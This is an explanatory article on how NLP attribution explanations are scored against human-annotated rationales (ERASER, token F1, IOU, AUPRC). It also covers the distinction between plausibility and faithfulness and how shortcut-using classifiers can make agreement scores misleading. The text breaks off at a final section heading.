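# Human-annotated rationales and the evaluation of what a model relies on

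## Human rationales and how explanations are scored against them

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and gives it one label from a fixed list. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. Current classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples. For each input, the network computes a probability for every label, and the probability of the label it outputs is its confidence. A confidence of 0.97 in "positive" comes without a reason, and the calculation that produces it involves millions of parameters, far too many for anyone to find the reason by reading them.

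Many researchers explain a model's output only by marking which words of the input mattered. They usually check these marks against a human rationale, meaning the words or sentences of an input that a person marked as evidence for its label. An agreement score is any measure of the overlap between the explanation and the human rationale.

An invented film review reads "A slow start but a wonderful, moving finish. 7/10", and a classifier labels it positive. People who look for the evidence mark "wonderful, moving". Of two rival explanations of the classifier's output, explanation A marks "wonderful, moving" and explanation B marks "7/10".

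### Where a model's marks come from

Marks like these usually come from an attribution method, which scores each part of an input for its importance to the model's output. Four attribution methods appear often in the literature.

- The gradient method uses the fact that a network turns each word into a list of numbers. It measures how strongly the score for the label would react to a tiny change in those numbers.
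- Integrated gradients starts from a blank input (typically all zeros), moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way.
- LIME deletes random subsets of the words, records the model's output on each damaged copy, and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output from the words still present. A word's weight in the formula is its importance.
- Attention weights are numbers that many networks compute anyway, to set how much each word contributes when the network combines information across the text. Researchers read them as importance scores.

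All four explanation methods give every word a score. Turning those scores into a set of marked words requires choosing how many of the top-ranked words to keep. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, keep as many as their human annotators marked on average.

### What the annotators did

Human rationales were first used to train classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko wanted a classifier to learn from fewer examples, so they had annotators highlight phrases in film reviews that gave a reason to see the film or not to see it. They then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The annotators were justifying a label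 and didn't need to know anything about the classifier.

The standard collection, *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), came later. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human rationales into one format so that researchers could compare explanations on the same data. The table gives the average text length in tokens (words and punctuation marks, as split by software) and two measures of annotator agreement, Cohen's kappa and F1, which are explained below.

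| Dataset | Task | What people marked | Tokens per text | Kappa | F1 between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a trial report say that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome? | Passages | 4,761 | none | none |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | Passages | 3,583 | 0.618 | 0.617 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | Phrases | 774 | 0.712 | 0.799 |
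| FEVER | Does a source support or refute a claim? | Sentences | 327 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| MultiRC | Is this candidate answer to a question about a passage true? | Sentences | 303 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| CoS-E | Pick the answer to a common-sense question | Words in the question | 28 | 0.619 | 0.654 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail a second, contradict it, or neither? | Words | 16 | 0.743 | 0.799 |

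The datasets came from separate projects, and "evidence" meant something slightly different in each. For CoS-E, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, 2019) showed crowd workers each question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. Workers had to highlight at least one word before moving on, and only one worker annotated each question. The MultiRC marks were originally a by-product of quality control. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Looking Beyond the Surface*, 2018) wanted questions that no single sentence could answer, so they had the question writers list the sentences each answer required and discarded any question that needed fewer than two or more than four. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction, but for a neutral pair they could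 mark words only in the second sentence.

Some labels have no evidence to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, give the example of a comment that contains no personal attack. The absence of offensive words justifies the label, but annotators cannot highlight words that aren't there. They make a similar criticism of the neutral pairs in e-SNLI, and recommend that researchers avoid human rationales that do not support the label on their own.

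The wording of the instructions affects what annotators mark, even when a text has plenty to mark. Chiang and Lee gave crowd workers 100 short film reviews under seven sets of instructions. Workers who saw examples with long, continuous highlights marked 45% of the words on average, while those told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the sentiment marked 21%. Chiang and Lee then scored the same attribution methods, applied to the same model, against each set of marks. Integrated gradients agreed with the word-removal marks better than the plain gradient did (0.47 to 0.42), but agreed less well with the long-highlight marks (0.34 to 0.41). This is one small experiment, and the pattern did not carry over neatly to CoS-E, but it shows that the wording of annotators' instructions can change how attribution methods rank.

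### Enough evidence, or all of it

The most important difference in instructions is whether annotators should mark enough evidence to justify the label or all of it. Zaidan and colleagues asked only for enough, telling annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything", and allowing them to skim a plot summary even at the risk of missing something.

DeYoung and colleagues saw that this would distort the scores, so they hired people to mark all the evidence in part of the data: two fluent English speakers for Movie Reviews, crowd workers for BoolQ, and four medical professionals for Evidence Inference. The share of text marked rose from 7–9% to 19% in Movie Reviews and from 1.4% to 4.5% in Evidence Inference. Judged against these exhaustive marks, the original annotators had left more than half of the evidence in these two datasets unmarked.

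For the other four datasets, DeYoung and colleagues treated the existing marks as more or less exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović dispute this for e-SNLI, because its creators accepted an explanation of a contradiction or a neutral pair if it highlighted just one piece of evidence. In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues measured how complete their own dataset's evidence was. Ordinary annotators had picked sentences that would by themselves give strong reason to believe or disbelieve a claim, with advice to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. For 1% of the data, expert annotators then searched the whole of Wikipedia for every usable sentence, with no suggested time limit. Of the sentences the ordinary annotators had chosen, 95% were also in the experts' set, but they had found only 72% of that set. Most of the worst shortfalls came from claims like "Akshay Kumar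 is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits. The organisers of a later competition on the same data, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), also found the evidence often incomplete, and had people check the extra sentences that competing systems found. ERASER keeps only claims whose evidence is in one document, so the gap there may well be smaller.

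An explanation can lose points for correctly marking evidence that the annotator left unmarked. Suppose a review contains the word "great" twice and the annotator marks only the first. The model may have used the second, but an explanation that correctly marks it would lose points, even though both words are equally good evidence.

### How far people agree with each other

Two annotators who each mark a tenth of a text at random will agree on 82% of the tokens, because they mostly agree on what to leave alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of tokens on which two people agree and c is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

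kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

In ERASER, kappa ranges from 0.618 for BoolQ to 0.854 for FEVER, which DeYoung and colleagues call substantial or better agreement. The figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the one for FEVER is based on 24 documents and the one for e-SNLI on 9,807. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, kappa compares each annotator with the majority, which raises it somewhat because the majority includes that annotator's own marks. Evidence Inference has no figure because only one medical professional read each article.

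In the 2007 film-review study, one paid student marked about 5 phrases per review and another marked about 10. About 70% of the first student's phrases overlapped with something the second had marked, but only 42% of the second's overlapped with the first's. Zaidan and colleagues also report four cases in which two annotators marked overlapping words to support opposite labels.

Agreement can be lower on more subjective tasks. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) use another measure of agreement between annotators, Krippendorff's alpha, and report 0.49 for the rationales in an English hate-speech dataset and 0.62 for those in a Portuguese one. They object to the usual practice of keeping only the words that a majority marked, which they say treats reasonable differences of opinion as noise.

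### The scores

ERASER has three main agreement scores. The simplest counts tokens. Precision is the share of the explanation's marked tokens that people also marked, recall is the share of the people's marked tokens that the explanation also marked, and token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Intersection-over-union (IOU) compares whole stretches of text. It divides the number of tokens that the explanation's stretch shares with the human-annotated one by the number of tokens in either. A result above 0.5 counts as a match, and the final score is an F1 over matches.

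In the film review, counting only words and treating "7/10" as one word, Explanation A marks exactly the two words that people marked, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1, and its IOU is 2/2 = 1. Explanation B shares no word with the human rationale, so it scores 0 on every measure. The measures differ on near misses. An explanation that marked "wonderful, moving finish" would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.8. Its IOU would be 2/3, which counts as a match and gets full credit. If it also marked the "a" before "wonderful", its token F1 would fall to 0.67, but its IOU would be exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so it would get no credit for a match.

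IOU F1 and token F1 can rank models differently on real data as well as in toy examples. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested a model with one part that selects words and another that classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained on human rationales scored higher on IOU F1 (0.124 against 0.012) but lower on token F1 (0.285 against 0.322) than the version trained without them.

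The third score, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), suits attribution methods because it needs no cut-off. One goes down the ranking of words, computes precision and recall after each word, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the human rationale is "wonderful" and "moving", and a method ranks "7/10" first, "wonderful" second and "moving" third. After the second word, recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/2. After the third, recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. One common way to compute the area is to average these two precisions, which gives about 0.58. The score would be 1 if the method ranked the two adjectives first.

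These numbers mean little without a floor and a ceiling. For AUPRC the floor is a random ranking, which scored 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. The two floors differ partly because people marked about 1% of each trial report in Evidence Inference and about 27% of each common-sense question in CoS-E. LIME scored 0.544 on CoS-E, below random. A sensible ceiling for token F1 is one person's score against others, shown in the last column of the table, which is only 0.617 on BoolQ.

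Researchers still use these scores, though they have moved on from the models on which DeYoung and colleagues first tried them. Muscato and colleagues describe ERASER as the common framework for evaluating hate-speech classifiers that learn from human rationales. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists IOU, token F1 and AUPRC among its measures of plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls agreement with human highlights a common proxy for plausibility. Researchers also compare human rationales with the explanations that language models give of their own predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit a text just enough to change their own prediction, and measured how well the explanations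 matched human rationales.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguished agreement with human rationales from faithfulness, which concerns what the model actually used. To measure faithfulness, they proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which track how the model's confidence changes as words are removed from the input. They called all of these metrics initial, and they released the test data publicly partly because they did not think the choice of metrics was settled.

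The film review shows why they kept the two apart. If most of the classifier's training reviews ended in a rating, it may have learned to use the rating and little else. If none of them had ratings, it could learn only from the words. Explanation A scores 1 and explanation B scores 0 in either case.

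## Plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties

Suppose the film-review classifier learned to use only the rating. Changing "7/10" to "2/10" in the example would make the output negative, but changing "wonderful, moving" to "dreary, endless" would not affect the confidence. Explanation B, which marks "7/10", is therefore right about this classifier, and Explanation A is wrong even though it matches the human rationale word for word.

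The usual names for this difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Explanation A is plausible but unfaithful, and explanation B is faithful but implausible. An explanation can also be both plausible and faithful, as A would be if the classifier had learned from the adjectives.

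Some systems have a separate component that writes a sentence to explain each output and is trained to imitate explanations people wrote. This training favours sentences that sound like a person's reasons, but it doesn't compare them with the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it mainly produces plausible explanations and doesn't guarantee faithful ones. People can also give plausible explanations that are unfaithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

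### The judge and the heat map

Jacovi and Goldberg use two cases to show why the difference matters. In one, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites previous convictions when the model relied on the defendant's postcode. An odd explanation might have made the judge suspicious, but this one gives the judge no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

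American lenders face a legal version of this problem. A lender that refuses someone credit must state its main reasons, and under official guidance these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the requirement partly to the hope that lenders who must explain themselves will discriminate less. The rule would do little to prevent discrimination if a lender could give a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

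In the other, deliberately artificial case, a heat map colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. It actually colours random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the output when they see sensible words coloured and doubt it when they see punctuation coloured, so they make better decisions, even though the colours carry no information about which words the model used. If the model is right about 80 of 100 reviews, a user who always follows it gets 80 right, and one who reverses its answer whenever punctuation is coloured gets all 100.

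Real explanations can have the same effect even when they are less extreme, because any correlation between how sensible they look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore accept users' performance as evidence that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful.

### Keeping human judgement out of the test

They extend the warning to people's opinions of explanations. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but a test of faithfulness should not ask them to judge its quality, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot write correct explanations for a model to learn from.

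This argument concerns people who only read the explanation. Someone who changes the rating in a review and sees the classifier's output change has good evidence that the classifier uses the rating, but that evidence comes from the experiment and would be just as good if the explanation looked absurd.

There is some direct evidence that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell what the model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the step-by-step text that some language models write before answering. They deleted one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and noted whether the later sentence's meaning changed. Then they showed 80 people four of the earlier sentences and asked which one had made a difference; exactly one had. People were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing,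 and nobody reached 50%. Even the most popular answer was right on only about 40% of the questions. The texts were solutions to school arithmetic problems, which the participants could easily follow.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend that tests of faithfulness not use gold labels, the labels that people assigned as correct. A wrong output needs explaining as much as a right one. Suppose a classifier labels a sarcastic review as positive because of its literal wording. A faithful explanation marks whatever led to that output, but a test based on the correct label would reward an explanation for marking signs of sarcasm that the classifier didn't use. Gold labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should do, so using them brings the test closer to measuring plausibility.

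They also advise researchers to state which property a test measures, and not to exempt models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Attention weights, for example, were treated as a built-in explanation until several papers cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

A test of faithfulness that doesn't use human judgement has to rely on the model's behaviour, so it must assume something about how behaviour relates to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions in the literature without endorsing them, and all three have counterexamples.

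The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two models that make the same predictions differently. Two simple programs for classifying film reviews are a counterexample. The word-first program looks for "wonderful" and answers "positive" as soon as it finds it. Otherwise, it looks for a rating of 6 or more and answers "positive" if it finds one and "negative" if it doesn't. The rating-first program makes the same two checks in the opposite order. The programs agree on every text, but on the example review the first stops at "wonderful" and the second at "7/10", so faithful explanations of the two should differ.

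Faithfulness is harder to test in language models because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a single run is not enough to decide whether an explanation is faithful.

The prediction assumption holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if its explanation changes when the input and output barely do. The rating-first program is a counterexample. It answers "positive" whether or not the example includes "7/10", but without the rating it relies on "wonderful", so a faithful explanation has to change too. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a missing comma can change a language model's answer. This is more a problem with the word "similar"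 than a counterexample, since two prompts that look the same to a person may not be close in any way that predicts the model's behaviour.

Under the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Heat maps depend on this assumption because they give every word one number. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a loan applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal with a method that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. This method credits each of the paired factors with 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting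 either of the paired factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

No choice of scores fixes this. Scores of 2 and 2 understate what the applicant would gain by correcting one factor, and scores of 4 and 4 add up to twice the real effect. Tests that delete words and measure the change in output usually assume linearity too.

### Faithful to what degree?

By 2020, researchers were regularly publishing counterexamples to show that particular explanation methods were not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive because every method would fail such a test. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two will differ for some inputs. The example review has nine words, counting "7/10" as one, so there are only 512 ways to highlight it. A network can process those words in vastly more ways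 than that, so very different calculations must produce the same highlight.

They therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and to be able to call a method faithful enough for practical use. Faithfulness might vary by model and task, so that a method worked well enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also vary by input, so that a method that fails in general could still be reliable for one kind of text or one particular decision. They left the measure for others to develop.

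An explanation can leave out nearly everything about a calculation and still be true, as "The classifier used the rating" does. The argument from lost information is therefore weaker than it seems. The omission misleads readers only if they take the explanation to be complete, so how faithful an explanation is depends on what it is supposed to tell them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about systems that put a model's internal activity into words, still adopts the graded view explicitly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds it into a formal definition, in which importance scores are faithful relative to a chosen set of interventions and margin of error. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the margin, and the model's training must have prepared it for the altered states the interventions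 produce.

### Accurate and still misread

Jacovi and Goldberg soon found their own requirement incomplete. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) looked at two-part models like the one DeYoung and colleagues tested on film reviews. In these models, a selector passes words from the text to a predictor. Researchers accepted those words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else.

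Suppose a model labels this invented review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is, but people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason to dislike a film. The model's selector, trained on human rationales, classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which reaches the same answer. A reader will conclude that the model misjudged an ambiguous word, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the output positive. In this case, training on human rationales led the model to give a plausible reason that conceals the real one.

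The selector could also signal the answer through the positions of the words it highlights, regardless of their meaning. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only those positions. For one two-part model, the classifier was right on 69% of a set of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, but it did no better than chance on reports of medical trials. They point out that this doesn't prove that any predictor used the signal. Evidence for different labels might simply tend to appear in different places.

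Jacovi and Goldberg explain the failures with a distinction from social psychology. Causal attribution is an account of which steps led to a result, and they equate it with faithfulness. Social attribution is the intention that an observer reads into those steps. For example, a reader may see a highlight as a summary made before the decision, or as evidence gathered to support a decision already made. They call a faithful explanation aligned when the model behaves as the reader assumes.

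As a remedy, they proposed letting the model decide on the full text first, then looking for a highlight that leads the same model to the same decision. Such a highlight can count only as supporting evidence. This guarantee is weak, because if the model answers "positive" whenever a review has no rating, both "wonderful, moving" and "slow start" pass the check. They recognised that many highlights could pass, and suggested choosing those that show why the model preferred one label to another.

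They rejected plausibility as a solution. They regard it as a goal of the explainer, who wants to persuade, whereas the recipient wants to understand the decision. When the decision is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the error harder to see.

Even a direct statement of importance can be misread. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences with the words in random shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but the word's length also mattered, and words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than their colour alone would predict. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important.

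The word-length effect reappeared in a German fact-checking task and with real integrated gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found it again with another attribution method and texts from Wikipedia. The sentiment effect appeared only in the original English study. If it holds more widely, some readers who see "7/10" marked in the brightest red will still attribute part of the model's prediction to "wonderful".

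### When either cue would be enough

The classifier in the running example relies on only one cue. Suppose another classifier has learned to use both the adjectives and the rating, and each adds 3 to the log-odds of "positive". With neither cue, the log-odds are 0 and the confidence is 0.5. With either one alone, the log-odds are 3 and the confidence is 0.953. With both, the log-odds are 6 and the confidence is 0.998.

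Whether this classifier relied on "7/10" depends on the definition of reliance. If relying on something means that the output would have been different without it, the classifier relied on neither the rating nor the adjectives. If it means that the thing was enough by itself to produce the output, the classifier relied on both.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, retold in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so anyone who removes one cause at a time will conclude that neither rock broke it. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise. The rating-first program is a case of preemption, because it stops at "7/10" and never looks for "wonderful". The program used the rating, but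 deleting the rating doesn't reveal this, since the output stays the same. In overdetermination, nothing singles out one cue as the real one.

Mueller offers a partial reply for the internal parts of networks. Causes there often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were known cases of preemption. But additive causes can still look redundant when a test measures confidence. In the classifier above, deleting one cue halves the log-odds but lowers the confidence by only 0.045, while deleting both lowers it by 0.498.

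Redundancy may also account for some of the errors that Levy and colleagues recorded. In one of their questions, the model solves a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints and writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The obvious source is an earlier sentence that gives the distance. Deleting that sentence made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did, so the test counted the latter as the correct answer. However, the model could also have taken the distance from the problem itself. Participants who chose the obvious sentence were wrong by the rules of the test, but may have misunderstood little about the model's reasoning.

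Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. A highlight can mean that the output depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, and the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues would choose between such measures by the explanation's purpose. Suppose a lender's model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and for one applicant both are. Correcting one changes nothing, so a method that considers each factor separately attributes the penalty to neither, although the applicant needs to know about both. Highlighting both would help, but a highlight cannot show whether the penalty required both factors or only one.

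### How recent papers use the terms

The wording of the definitions has changed little. Herrewijnen and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying decision process, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives much the same definition.

Plausibility is now defined more loosely. For Herrewijnen and colleagues, it covers both how convincing an explanation is and how well it fits human reasoning. In the survey, an explanation is plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) defines plausibility as human satisfaction and credits that definition to Jacovi and Goldberg, although they wrote about how convincing an explanation is. Under all of these definitions, plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen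 and colleagues note that an explanation with medical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its faulty reasoning.

The larger disagreement is over how to measure faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test uses a substitute, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that different substitutes may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that standard, the same explanation would work equally well for the word-first and rating-first programs, because both answer "positive" if the review contains "wonderful" or a rating of at least 6. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, the explanation must give the reasoning behind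 the output, which for the example review is "wonderful" in the word-first program and "7/10" in the rating-first program.

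## Does agreement with human evidence show what the model used?

Papers that introduce an attribution method often support it with an example in which the method marks the words a person would choose. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe one from 2018. A restaurant review contains the words "used to be my favorite", and the developers of a method called contextual decomposition argued that it beat its rivals because only their method scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. That is certainly how a person reads the phrase. To conclude that the classifier read it that way too, one needs an argument like this:

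1. Human rationales identify the evidence for the label.
2. An accurate model uses that evidence.
3. So an explanation that matches the human rationale reports what the model used.

The conclusion follows for any input on which both premises hold. But both fail for many inputs, and the agreement score does not show which ones.

### What human marks leave out

How much annotators mark depends on their instructions, and many stop once they have marked enough evidence for the label. They can also leave out something essential. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) give the example of a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale omits the album's title, without which the release date could belong to any album. In another of their examples, the annotator marked only one of two personal attacks in a Wikipedia comment, although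 the instructions were to mark every attack.

Some crowd workers submit marks that are not evidence of anything. Before their experiment on instructions, Chiang and Lee tried recruiting workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Although they warned that they would reject any submission with no marks, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions from workers with approval rates above 80% had none, compared with about 1.7% from workers with rates above 95%. Other workers marked only the first word of each text, or scattered marks over punctuation and words like "the". Even some workers with the platform's highest qualification did this consistently, so Chiang and Lee chose their annotators by hand after a trial.

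The annotators behind the standard datasets may well have been better than this. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues required an approval rate above 98%. But the annotators' quality is hard to check: Chiang and Lee reviewed the documentation of all seven ERASER datasets and found none that specified both the annotators' qualifications and their detailed instructions. Researchers who report agreement scores on these datasets often cannot say exactly what the annotators counted as evidence.

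Better documentation would not help with labels that apply because something is absent from the text, such as "no personal attack". In the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues studied, people marked 35% of the words on average when there was an attack and less than 5% when there wasn't. If the human rationale is empty, any explanation that marks anything has a precision of 0, and recall is undefined.

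Researchers usually deal with this by leaving such labels out. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) used a hate-speech dataset with no human rationales for normal posts, so they scored explanations only for the hate-speech class. They also dropped the neutral tweets from a sentiment dataset, because the annotators had mostly marked the whole tweet. These choices are sensible, but the hate-speech score then excludes harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flagged, and the people who wrote those posts would have an especially good reason to want an explanation.

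A model can use the absence of evidence to predict a label. Fact-checking datasets often include claims labelled "not enough information", and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) classifies the ways researchers construct them. Some methods pair the claim with related text that doesn't settle it. Others supply no evidence, or the same placeholder every time. A person has nothing to mark in the placeholder, but a model can learn that it always goes with "not enough information". The placeholder is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that people don't regard as evidence.

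### Accurate answers without the question

Ju and colleagues tested the second premise on RACE, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about reading passages. They trained a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, on the passages, questions and answer options together. It chose the right option for 65.7% of the items. They then replaced every question with an empty string and ran the same model again. It kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had got wrong). For most of these unchanged answers, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

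The model answered at least 45% of all the items correctly without a question (65.7% × 68.4%), compared with 25% for guessing among four options. People normally need the question and would mark parts of the passage that bear on it. Ju and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of this model may look wrong to people, and that researchers therefore cannot treat human rationales as the correct answer when scoring attribution methods.

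The experiment shows that the model often didn't need the question. It doesn't show that the model ignored the question when it had one, because the question and some other cue might each have been enough. The other cue may also have been a reasonable one to use. In the sample item that Ju and colleagues print, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so anyone could guess that the question is about somebody's attitude. Still, the experiment shows that for most items, an accuracy of 65.7% is only weak evidence that the model read the questions.

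Much stronger models can also answer without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the answer options from three sets of exam-style questions. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, most with four options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown neither the image nor the question scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. Each question has ten options, so guessing would give 10%.

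The same paper cautions that a model need not use such cues when it also has the question. The evidence on this is mixed. On ARC and a college-level question set, the models that Balepur and colleagues tested did far better with the questions than without them, so they clearly used the questions for many items. On a harder, graduate-level set, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well without the questions as with them when they had to answer immediately, but the gap widened noticeably when they could reason first.

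Balepur and colleagues also argue that answering from the options is not always a flaw. They sorted 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on a superficial cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to guess the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. The traces are the models' own accounts of their reasoning. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on them and treat them as "soft evidence".

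One of their cases didn't depend on trusting the trace. A question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, and the reason in its trace was that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove as the right answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

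*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, supports the distinction between clever and superficial strategies. Models were much more accurate on questions that they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on questions that the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts than on the rest. So a model's ability to answer without the question is a poor indicator of whether it relies on superficial shortcuts.

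A faithful explanation can disagree with human rationales even when the model's reasoning is clever. In CoS-E, annotators could mark words only in the question. If a model works out the answer from the options alone, a faithful explanation marks the options and scores 0 for agreement with the annotators.

### Where the score ranks explanations backwards

The earlier film review ("A slow start but a wonderful, moving finish. 7/10") shows what happens to the conclusion when the second premise fails. The human rationale is "wonderful, moving". The table gives the agreement scores of a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for each kind of classifier.

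| What the classifier relied on | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The adjectives, as people would | Marks "wonderful, moving", scores 1 | Marks "7/10", scores 0 |
| The rating, a shortcut | Marks "7/10", scores 0 | Marks "wonderful, moving", scores 1 |

The score ranks the right explanation first if the classifier relied on the adjectives and the wrong one first if it relied on the rating. In the second case, an unfaithful explanation could also mark "slow start" and score 0, the same as the faithful one. One would already have to know what the classifier relied on to know whether to trust the ranking.

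Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the classifier relies on the adjectives in 60 of 100 similar reviews and on the rating in the other 40. A faithful method averages 0.6 for agreement with the human rationales, while a method that always marks the adjectives averages 1. The gap equals the share of reviews in which the classifier used the rating as a shortcut, so the ranking is least reliable for the models that most need checking because they use shortcuts often.

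### Explainers that learn to match people

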